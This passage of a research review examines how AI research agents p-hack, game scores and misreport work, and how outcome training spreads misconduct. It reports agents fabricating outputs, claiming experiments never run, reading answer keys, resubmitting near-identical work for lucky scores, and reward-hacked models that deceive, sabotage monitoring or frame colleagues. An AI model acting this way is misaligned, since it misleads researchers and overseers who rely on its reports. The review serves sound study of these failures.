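Most of these analyses passed review. An AI reviewer that saw a summary of each specification found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between the opposing beliefs. Miao and colleagues calculated the gaps described above from those 137 reports. They also had people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields judge 40 of the reports, with three judges for each. For 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three judges passed the report.

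Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing answers came mainly from sound analyses, but the reviews are weaker evidence for this than the pass rates suggest. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports. If the AI reviewer also passed about 86% of that sample, it and the human majority would have agreed on about 28 reports even if each had passed reports at random at its own rate. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers tend to accept such analyses, but it doesn't establish whether the analyses are sound.

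These reviewers saw roughly what a reader of a published paper sees. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) instead gave an AI auditor the full record of each run, including the code and its output. They ran four models 4,946 times on three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The instructions came in five versions. One was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, one called it plausible, one asked for supporting specifications within normal practice, and one openly encouraged p-hacking.

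The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the instruction that encouraged p-hacking than under the one that called the hypothesis implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the p-hacking instruction and 53% under the milder request for supporting specifications, compared with 21% to 23% under the other three. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the difference in support but did not eliminate it. Seeing the full record probably helped the auditor. But many of these agents were explicitly encouraged to search and overstated what they found, so their faults were also easier to detect than those of agents with only a stated belief.

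The biggest difference was in the programming study, a randomised trial. This seems to conflict with Asher's finding that pressure inflated estimates most when the design was flexible, since a randomised trial usually leaves an analyst fewer choices. But Asher's finding is about the size of estimates, and the difference here is in yes-or-no verdicts. When the evidence is borderline, a small change in the analysis can reverse a verdict even if it hardly moves the estimate.

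### When a belief makes little difference

Bertran and colleagues found that calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller effect when they tested agents on the immigration question that Miao's agents had studied. They ran the coding agents Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions, then another 20 times each with an opening line telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

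The average estimate did not change detectably for either agent, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both. Human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, and neutral teams averaged −0.001. Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in five of 20 runs with the belief and two without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, and Codex's conclusions changed even less. The belief also did not make the agents more likely to choose the measures and samples that anti-immigration researchers tend to choose.

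Some of the conflict with Miao's results comes from what the two teams measured. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents that had a belief with agents that had none, which should produce a smaller difference. Alizadeh's estimates are also averages over all the statistical models that an agent fitted, so they leave out the effect of choosing one to report. Differences between AI models and the freedom to choose what to estimate seem less important, because Miao and colleagues got similar gaps with Codex and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

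The amount of searching probably matters too. Miao's agents had to fit 100 models and could see their results as they went. In the first round, before any feedback, belief made almost no difference to them either. Bertran and colleagues set a time limit but did not require a long search. The simplest explanation for all three results is that a belief has little effect on a short analysis but steers a long one. An experiment could test this by keeping the belief the same and changing the number of rounds.

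If this explanation is correct, short tests will make research agents look safer than they are, because developers want agents that can work for days and try thousands of analyses.

### A different verdict on similar estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents a stronger instruction, to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The estimates again changed little. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex. But Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex did so in five, up from three.

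Checking only the estimates would not have revealed the change in Claude Code's conclusions. In one run, the agent adopted a rule of counting how many effects pointed in the expected direction, and declared support because 16 of 18 did. In another, the agent recognised that the answer depended on which summary it used, and chose the more favourable one over the test its own plan called for.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the new verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans specified in advance what would count as support, compared with eight of 20 under the stronger instruction. But missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. Claude Code declared support in none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule, but in 18 of the 20 runs under the stronger instruction, including at least six of the eight with a rule. Either the rules in those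 runs were easier to satisfy or Claude Code ignored them in its conclusions, and there is some evidence for both. Strict rules requiring several significant results became rarer, and only two conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten.

The user instructed the agents to select favourable results, and Claude Code did roughly that. The experiment therefore measures obedience more than any tendency to p-hack unprompted. The reports can still do harm, because a reader who never sees the instruction has no way to know that the verdict followed from it.

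Similar pressure can lead AI agents to fabricate results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code and Codex tried to reproduce published results. In some cases, both agents had correctly concluded that they could not complete the analysis, but when an instruction encouraged them to confirm the published finding, they dropped this conclusion and made up plausible outputs, using numbers from the paper to fill the gaps. Codex had largely resisted the pressure on the immigration data, so an agent's good behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

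### Whether agents vary less than people

People also disagree when nobody puts pressure on them. In the original study of referees and red cards, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. If AI agents nearly always chose the same analysis, p-hacking by rerunning them would be harder because there would be fewer different results to select from.

A comparison from finance seems at first to support this. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, repeated a study in which 164 human teams had tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. They gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions, without any pressure towards a result. Its estimates varied much less than the human teams' estimates, especially for hypotheses that required more judgement. Its choices of method also varied less. It usually estimated trends the same way, almost never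 used daily data and rarely removed outliers.

Although the AI runs agreed with one another, their typical estimate on the more complex hypotheses differed systematically from the typical human one. The difference remained when Huang and colleagues compared the AI estimate with only the best human work. They call these differences "errors" but do not claim that the humans were right. Still, a hundred runs that agree because they share a tendency provide much less confirmation than a hundred independent teams that agree.

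The finance experiment also gave the model little opportunity to search for a wanted result. The trading data were confidential, so GPT-5.2 saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers. It revised code that failed or left out required results. An agent that can look at the data can change its analysis in response to what it finds. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about the quality of trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The agents' results varied considerably, and they often chose different measures.

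Both findings can be true, since AI analysts' results can vary considerably and still vary less than those of human teams. The comparison also depends on the number of runs. Alizadeh and colleagues report that a single run explored more of the possible analyses than a single human team, but 20 runs of the same agent were less diverse than 20 human teams. Bertran and colleagues combined four models with five sets of instructions and got results that ranged from negative to positive for the same hypothesis.

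One agent's natural consistency is therefore weak protection against a user who wants a particular answer, because the user can change the instructions, switch models or ask for a longer search. From the agents' work on the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications that had passed AI review. Of these, 71% gave negative estimates, but over a thousand did not. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic, the m-value, that measures how unusual a reported result is within such a collection.

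### Why an instruction is not a reward

All these experiments changed the input to a model that had already been trained. None trained a model by rewarding it for the results it reported, so they cannot show whether such rewards cause p-hacking. An agent given an anti-immigration persona, for example, received no reward for a negative estimate and may simply have imitated a researcher with strong anti-immigration views.

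The effect of training could be stronger or weaker. A model can refuse an instruction, as Asher's agents did, but if it sometimes searches for the wanted result and is rewarded only when it does, training will gradually make refusals less common. But a developer who rewarded correct answers on simulated data might remove much of the selection that Gunsilius and colleagues observed.

A reward can strengthen a model's habit of p-hacking only if the model already p-hacks occasionally. The experiments help with this step of the argument about training, because the agents search for favourable results, at least when instructed in a way that encourages it. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding in only about half of its attempts on data with no real effects, so a reward for significance could still raise that rate.

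## How AI research agents behave when their output is scored

The agents in the previous section had instructions that favoured a particular answer. Developers more often give a research agent a task, tell it how they will judge the work and let it work alone for hours or days. Several teams published detailed records of such runs in 2025 and 2026. The faults they found depended a good deal on whether the agents were working towards a single number, a finished paper, credit from other agents or a satisfied user.

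Many of the agents' faults would be familiar to scientists, such as picking the best of several results or overstating a finding. Others, such as describing experiments that never took place, are rare among people, or at least rarely admitted. In the 2012 survey of psychologists, far more respondents admitted to selective reporting than to falsifying data. If agents fail in the same ways as people, most of their faults should be the familiar ones.

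### A single number

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) provides the clearest example of a single score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, a small-scale version of a problem people will face if they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the human teacher and gives a stronger model examples of what it considers good answers. The Claude copies looked for ways to help the stronger model outperform the weak one.

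The score is called the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{teacher}}$ is the weak model's performance, $A_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after learning from it but would have got 80% from correct answers, the score is 0.75.

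Two human researchers spent seven days refining four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. The agents could send each idea to a server for a score and share their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Luck cannot account for most of this gain, although an agent that tries many ideas and keeps the top scorer will overstate its gain, as the section on formal models explained. The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks, and Anthropic then tested the best two on tasks the agents had not seen. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic used its normal training system to apply the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. That was a single trial of one method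 with a simple scoring scheme, so it is weak evidence that the method fails on large models. But Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. Findings by human scientists that hold only in the original laboratory have a similar weakness, which can arise without any misreporting.

The agents also gamed the task. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the strong model's most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, an agent realised that it could run the program against some tests and read off the result. Both tricks would raise the score without showing anything about how to learn from a weak supervisor. Anthropic caught and disqualified them. They are closer to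 a student finding the answer key than to p-hacking, because the agents got the right answers in a way that made the experiment pointless.

When a score is noisy, agents can use a cruder tactic, which is to resubmit nearly the same work until it happens to score well. In 2026, AI safety researchers set groups of four to six Claude agents to work for up to 16 hours at a time, with a leaderboard that showed every submission's score. One agent decided that the score depended mostly on chance and submitted more than ten nearly identical versions of its work, hoping one would get lucky. On another task, an AI judge scored a blog post, and the agents made about 150 submissions while hardly changing the post, because the same text sometimes got a higher score. The agents kept trying to raise the score even after the researchers told them to go back to collecting evidence.

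On a third task the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that did what the researchers wanted. This was the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat went similarly. This suggests that a score can distract an agent that would otherwise do reasonable research, though the three tasks also differed in other ways. The blog post, for example, had to argue for a conclusion the researchers had chosen in advance.

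An evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI found behaviour much closer to human selective reporting. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had done many almost identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their own records show they knew. Once Epoch removed the effect of selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

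### A finished paper

Agents that write papers have more to misreport. In September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. Both systems belong to an earlier generation of agents. The AI Scientist v2, for instance, wrote its code with o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025.

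Machine-learning researchers normally fit a model on training data, compare versions on validation data and use a separate test set once, at the end. Both systems had a component that compared finished experiments and chose one to develop or report, and their designers had given it access to the test scores. Luo and colleagues gave this component sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. A component that did not use the test scores would have chosen the same experiments as before.

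After the test scores were swapped, the share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2 it fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials the system chose the bottom-ranked experiment, which had the best test score and which it had never chosen before the swap. Picking a result after seeing the test scores is similar to p-hacking. But the people who built the systems bear much of the blame, because they let the component that chooses experiments see those scores.

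The same team also tested whether the systems cheated with the test data, by giving each one a dataset with so many wrong labels that an honest method should get at most about 70% or 80% right, depending on the version. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% three times and 97% once. Luo and colleagues found that it had run its experiments on a smaller sample or on data it had made up, but had not peeked at the test data. Its papers sometimes did not disclose the switch. Human scientists also drop inconvenient data without saying so, but replacing the assigned dataset with an invented one is much less like ordinary human practice.

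The systems' other choices looked more arbitrary than calculated to improve their results. When Luo and colleagues supplied two equally sensible measures of accuracy and made one look worse, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one. The choice depended partly on which measure the instructions listed first. Asked to select four of 20 test datasets, Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2, however, did tend to choose datasets that would make its results look good. It took 47% of its datasets from the easiest group when it had information about how well earlier methods had done, compared with 18% without that information.

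Much stronger models still wrote unreliable papers a year later. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for unpublished research directions that followed from their own papers. One problem was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output becomes useless. The scientists also set conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five chances to review and improve their work. Their instructions included the conditions and the standards of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must match an entry in the logs.

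None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. An AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, graded every paper four times after examining its code and logs. Lee and colleagues then sorted the integrity failures into seven overlapping groups. The last column compares each group with its nearest human equivalent.

| Fault | Papers, out of 135 | Nearest human fault |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 | Careless reporting |
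| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Careless reporting |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 | Falsification, which few scientists admit |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 | Selection after seeing results |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Overstatement |
| The paper misreports results for existing methods | 15 | Careless reporting or overstatement |
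| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 | Falsification |

False claims of completed work appeared in half of all papers, even though the agents' instructions included a warning about conduct. Selective reporting and overstatement, the faults we would expect from the comparison with human science, appeared in far fewer. The judge may have missed some selective reporting, because an agent that leaves out a result can still write a paper that matches its code.

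GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and all three with openly available weights, never passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues count about 18 integrity conditions that the judge applied to each paper, and a paper had to meet all of them to pass. On average, a paper failed three or four. When Lee and colleagues required agents to meet only 90% of the conditions, GPT-6-Astra passed on 13 papers and the next two agents on nine each, but the other six still passed on none. Nobody had pursued these research directions before, so there are no human papers to compare with the agents' papers.

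Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see how the faults arose. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check as proof that the work was finished. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had run, but based the program on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A paper that relied on this check would claim work that nobody had done, even if the agent had not intended to deceive anyone.

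In 34 of the runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and carried on regardless. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that its method had missed a target and did worse than the existing method on all three new materials. It reported these results honestly but gave up without trying another approach. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also found that agents were bad at backing out of dead ends, and rejected both papers they received.

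### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers back to the agents' files and found that most of the unsupported ones were misattributed rather than invented. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 158 had the right source and 53 did not. Of those 53, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the files. After adjusting for how it had chosen the numbers, the team estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

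In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as if it were an average error. Another paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method, but the files recorded that value for the method it was supposed to beat. A third said a quantum circuit had grown by a factor of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was the time in seconds that a step had taken. The judge's notes also include papers that misdescribed the work, such as one that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

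The agents' worst-looking fault, reporting unsupported numbers, seems more human given how often published papers contain numerical errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. Most such errors are probably slips, but they are still serious if a reader relies on the number. A simple search for the number in the agent's files won't reliably catch them, since it would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples.

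Knowing whether the errors favoured the agent's own method would tell us more about their cause. Careless mistakes should hurt the method about as often as they help it, while an agent that has learned to produce impressive results should make mostly errors that help. Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the errors by where each number came from, not by which method it favoured, so their data can't distinguish the two explanations. The fidelity of 0.9992 did favour the agent's method, but it is only one case.

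Their headline figures also depend on the judge. When they had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again, it passed 12, compared with six for GPT-6-Astra, and the two judges disagreed about eight papers. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight agents last, so the order seems more reliable than the number of failures.

An agent that satisfies the judge may still be careless in parts of a paper the judge doesn't check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certifies a number only if the surrounding words match its source. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 14% of those in Claude Opus 5.5's, although the judge had given the two agents fairly close integrity ratings. The program misses many sound numbers, so 14% is a minimum. But it missed them about equally often for different agents, which suggests that the gap is real. A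 possible explanation for the close ratings is that the judge checks only two or three prominent numbers in each paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually gets those right.

For any one agent, longer runs were no less honest. Papers that failed the integrity check took a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3 for those that passed, because the less reliable agents were also slower. The result for individual agents is evidence against the simple idea that agents lose track of the truth as they work. It does not contradict the previous section's suggestion that a belief influences a long analysis more than a short one, since these agents had no particular answer to favour.

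Some developers report much better results. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud AI Research system that tried to beat the best published score on 107 AI problems and succeeded on 86. Nam and colleagues audited the system's papers and found that the code reproduced the reported scores, the methods matched the code, and none of the 1,814 references was invented. If that is right, pursuing a score does not have to produce false reports. But each of these problems had a score to beat, whereas about half of those in *Into the Unknown* required the agent to work out what to measure. Nam and colleagues were also auditing their own system, and rerunning the final code would not reveal whether an agent had tried many methods on the same test data and kept one that scored well by chance.

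### Credit from other agents

Human scientists respond to colleagues as well as to scores, and some developers have built communities of agents to see how they behave. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports on 936 agents in 35 laboratories that shared a preprint server and chat rooms for twelve weeks. People supplied the computers, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes the results in detail.

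In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing them. Negative results were cited as often as positive ones once the community gave both the same credit. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of registered reports did so.

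That figure is the opposite of what publication bias would produce, and it suggests that agents do not insist on positive results when those results earn no extra credit. It does not show that the findings were sound, because a community that tests poor ideas, or tests good ones badly, will also get mostly negative results. If a null result earns full credit, an agent has no need to p-hack, but it also has little reason to run an experiment large enough to detect an effect. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents mistook the lack of a significant effect for proof that no effect existed. Many people make the same mistake, and here it would not help an agent earn more credit, so poor statistical judgement is a more likely explanation than credit-seeking.

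Overstatement was common too. In the last week, the agents founded their own journal, which flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as evidence that self-improving AI systems "collapse".

The journal also received papers with more serious faults. Its AI editor read the code behind three submissions and found that it didn't match the paper's claims in any of them. One program had looked up the answer key. Another had given a model the functions it was supposed to discover. A third had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, which in a human laboratory would count as falsifying data. Soon after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew the paper.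 Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Few human authors would withdraw a paper so readily, though an agent has no career to protect.

The agents were less adventurous than people. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones) with 166 conference papers by humans. A new method, measure, phenomenon or problem appeared in 90% of the human papers but only 20% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a fault in a test that the agents had built themselves. When agents could see one another's scores, they converged on whichever approach was leading early on. Anthropic's nine agents also settled on much the same ideas when they were not given different starting points. Competition similarly leads some scientists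 to stick to safe topics, but the agents may simply have thought alike because most of them ran on the same few models.

*A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a second community, Research City, which has a different credit system that rewards proposals. An agent that proposes to test a claim gets its funding whether or not the claim survives, so a negative result does not reduce its laboratory's credit. Research City's papers include negative results, a failed prediction and an unresolved disagreement among several laboratories. Both communities report plenty of bad news under rules that do not punish it. Neither ran the same agents under rules that reward only good news, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to this reporting.

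Some evidence suggests that agents do not look for null results on their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports a study in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed that an effect would be absent, which people do more freely. An agent may therefore report the failures it encounters honestly but still rarely choose a project meant to show that an effect is absent.

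### A satisfied user

In commercial use, the person judging the output often wants good news. Companies run A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Meta that helps employees retrieve and interpret these comparisons. "In a number of sessions", the assistant recommended p-hacking, for example by leaving out days on which the new version had done badly.

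Sometimes the employee had asked for this kind of help. One wanted to know whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. If a test runs for four weeks, the new version makes no difference, and the weeks are independent, at least one of the four will look significant about 19% of the time. Searching every overlapping seven-day period will turn up a significant one more often. Another employee had found that removing a certain date would make the result significant, and asked the assistant to look for valid reasons to remove it. That request resembles the wording that got past the agents' refusals in Asher's experiment.

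Daley and colleagues attribute the assistant's advice to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. They do not say how often it happened, so the report shows that the problem occurs in real use but not how common it is. They also point out that each extra comparison now takes seconds, whereas it once took hours of an analyst's time, which limited the search.

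The assistant's design makes the episode more informative. The model chose which analyses to run, but ordinary software calculated every number in its reports and rejected any table or figure without a recorded source. These safeguards should prevent most of the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, but they did nothing to stop p-hacking, because a result from a carefully chosen week can still be calculated correctly. Developers may therefore find it easier to fix faults that are unfamiliar in human science, such as misplaced numbers, than familiar ones such as p-hacking.

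### Where the faults come from

None of these studies changed the agents' training, so, like the experiments in the previous section, they cannot show how outcome training affects a model. The score appeared in the instructions, on a leaderboard or in the software around the model.

The developers of these models almost certainly trained them on outcomes of some kind, such as passing software tests, which may have taught the models to treat a passed check as a finished job. The weak checks that Lee and colleagues saw in 58 of 64 runs fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if the agents lacked the judgement to design a better check or copied the habits of hurried human programmers. The surrounding software matters too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the program that asked agents whether their work was complete failed much more often to run for some Claude agents than for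 others.

Comparing models also does not show whether outcome training makes agents less honest. Newer models passed the integrity check on more papers. Claude Opus 5 passed on none and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while OpenAI's agents went from six with GPT-5.6-Sol to 11 with GPT-6-Astra. One might expect the opposite if more outcome training reduced honesty. But companies change many things between versions, and they may have trained the newer models for honesty as well as for results, so it is hard to tell what caused either a good or a bad score.

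## What training on outcomes does to a model

Several experiments have tested how rewards during training change a model's behaviour, which the studies in the previous two sections did not do. Most used programming tasks instead of research, because an experimenter can leave a loophole in the tests that score a program and count how often the model uses it. Others trained models to propose research ideas or write abstracts, using a reward that stood in for other scientists' opinions.

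### From rigged tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat at programming. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's training process whose tests had loopholes. For example, a program could quit before any test had run, and the scoring software would record a pass. The team taught the model about such tricks, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on invented articles about them. They then rewarded the model for passing the tests, and it learned to cheat.

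*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the misconduct spread well beyond programming tests, with the model becoming far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated, but the misconduct no longer spread. One explanation is that when a model cheats although it is not supposed to, training strengthens disobedience along with the trick, whereas a model that uses a trick the prompt permits is being obedient. Rogero warns that researchers do not really understand why the method works, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026)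 warns that common remedies can hide the misconduct until something in the context triggers it.

The spread is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. When the prompt described the tricks, all four learned to use them, even though it also told them not to. But even in the runs with the most misconduct, the rate averaged only about 4% to 6% across the team's tests.

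Most of the increase came from two tests. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can then invent a violation. After training on fictional articles about the tricks and then on the coding tasks, the smallest model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. The largest model's misconduct barely rose in one version of the experiment and fell in another. Inoculation prompts did not clearly help, but the team tried each one in only one run.

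Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained some copies of the model on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and other copies on a version with the loopholes closed. They repeated each condition several times. Misconduct rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat, and the rise came when the cheating began. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that did not. This is close to the controlled comparison that the argument about scientists needs, except that the task was programming.

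Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to cheating before it learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then defended cheating when questioned, but after it learned to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In a further experiment, the documents linked cheating to ethical views that the model had not connected with it before, and models that learned to cheat took on those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on such documents can create a new association but does not easily break an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character.

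If they are right, the effects of rewarding a habit depend on what the model already associates with it. Quitting before the tests run is plainly cheating, but p-hacking is less clear-cut. Most psychologists in the 2012 survey thought the questionable practices they admitted to were defensible, and a model trained on many scientific papers may have picked up the same attitude. Rewarding significant results might teach it to p-hack without making it worse in other ways, but these experiments did not test that.

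Teaching a model rules against cheating gives little protection if later training rewards cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of a small OpenAI model to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained these copies and an ordinary copy on coding tasks with loopholes. The ordinary copy's cheating rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%. The copies that had learned the rules also learned to cheat, even when the team kept rewarding them for following the rules on other prompts. They still cheated less than the ordinary copy on short writing tasks, which were unlike the tasks used in training.

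Models can also learn to cheat from examples, without any reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained on demonstrations of low-stakes cheating then cheated in new ways and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. How much the cheating carries over depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of exploits could each find about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to look for them. When nobody asked, one still used exploits in about 25% of cases and the other in under 5%. A model's ability to cheat is therefore partly separate from its inclination to cheat, and a developer who tests only one may misjudge the other.

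### Rewards that imitate other scientists

Scientists' careers depend on reviews and citations, and some developers now base models' rewards on both. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, a model that writes papers and receives its reward from a second model trained to imitate human reviewers' scores. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that proposes research ideas and receives a higher reward for ideas likely to attract citations.

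In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to propose ideas, using predicted citations as the reward. To make the predictions, they sorted computer science papers into five groups by citations per year and trained a second model to predict a paper's group from its goal and central idea. It was right 48% of the time. By majority vote, three AI judges rated 52% of the first model's ideas as impactful after training, compared with 31% before. The judges' individual figures after training ranged from 20% to 82%, but all three preferred the trained model's ideas.

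Training made the ideas more concrete. In one published example, about detecting fake faces, the trained model produced a named system, a list of its components and a claim that it achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks with far fewer labelled examples than usual, although nobody had built or tested it. The original model's idea on the same topic contained no such claim. One example cannot show how common this is, and the model may have picked up the phrase during earlier training on descriptions of real papers. Because nobody tested the ideas, the higher ratings could reflect better ideas or just more persuasive descriptions.

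A model rewarded for an AI judge's verdict can learn to earn the reward without doing the task. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave a model a research question from a real paper and rewarded it if a judge decided that its idea matched the paper's abstract. In early versions, the model learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague, or specific but irrelevant. It also learned to submit an empty placeholder, "... the answer part ...". The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own idea with the abstract and awarded full marks.

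Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and eventually replaced it with a panel of AI judges that debate each idea. In a set of 177 labelled examples, the first judge was wrong about 15% of the ideas it rewarded, and the panel was wrong about none. But the team had used the same examples to choose between versions, so this result probably makes the panel look better than it is, as the best of many benchmark results does. A low error rate on fixed examples also gives limited protection, because training moves the model towards whatever errors remain.

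*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a similar failure in a model trained to write scientific abstracts. The grader checked eight features separately, such as the research area, the organism and the sample size. The model produced one short sentence that mentioned all of them and scored eight out of eight.

These cases suggest when trained models will fail in the same ways as people. Human reviewers can also be swayed by technical detail and inflated claims, so a model rewarded by a grader with that weakness may learn to oversell as human authors do. A human reviewer would reject an empty placeholder, so authors have no reason to submit one, but a model may learn to if its grader accepts it. The grader's weaknesses may predict a model's faults better than the history of science does.

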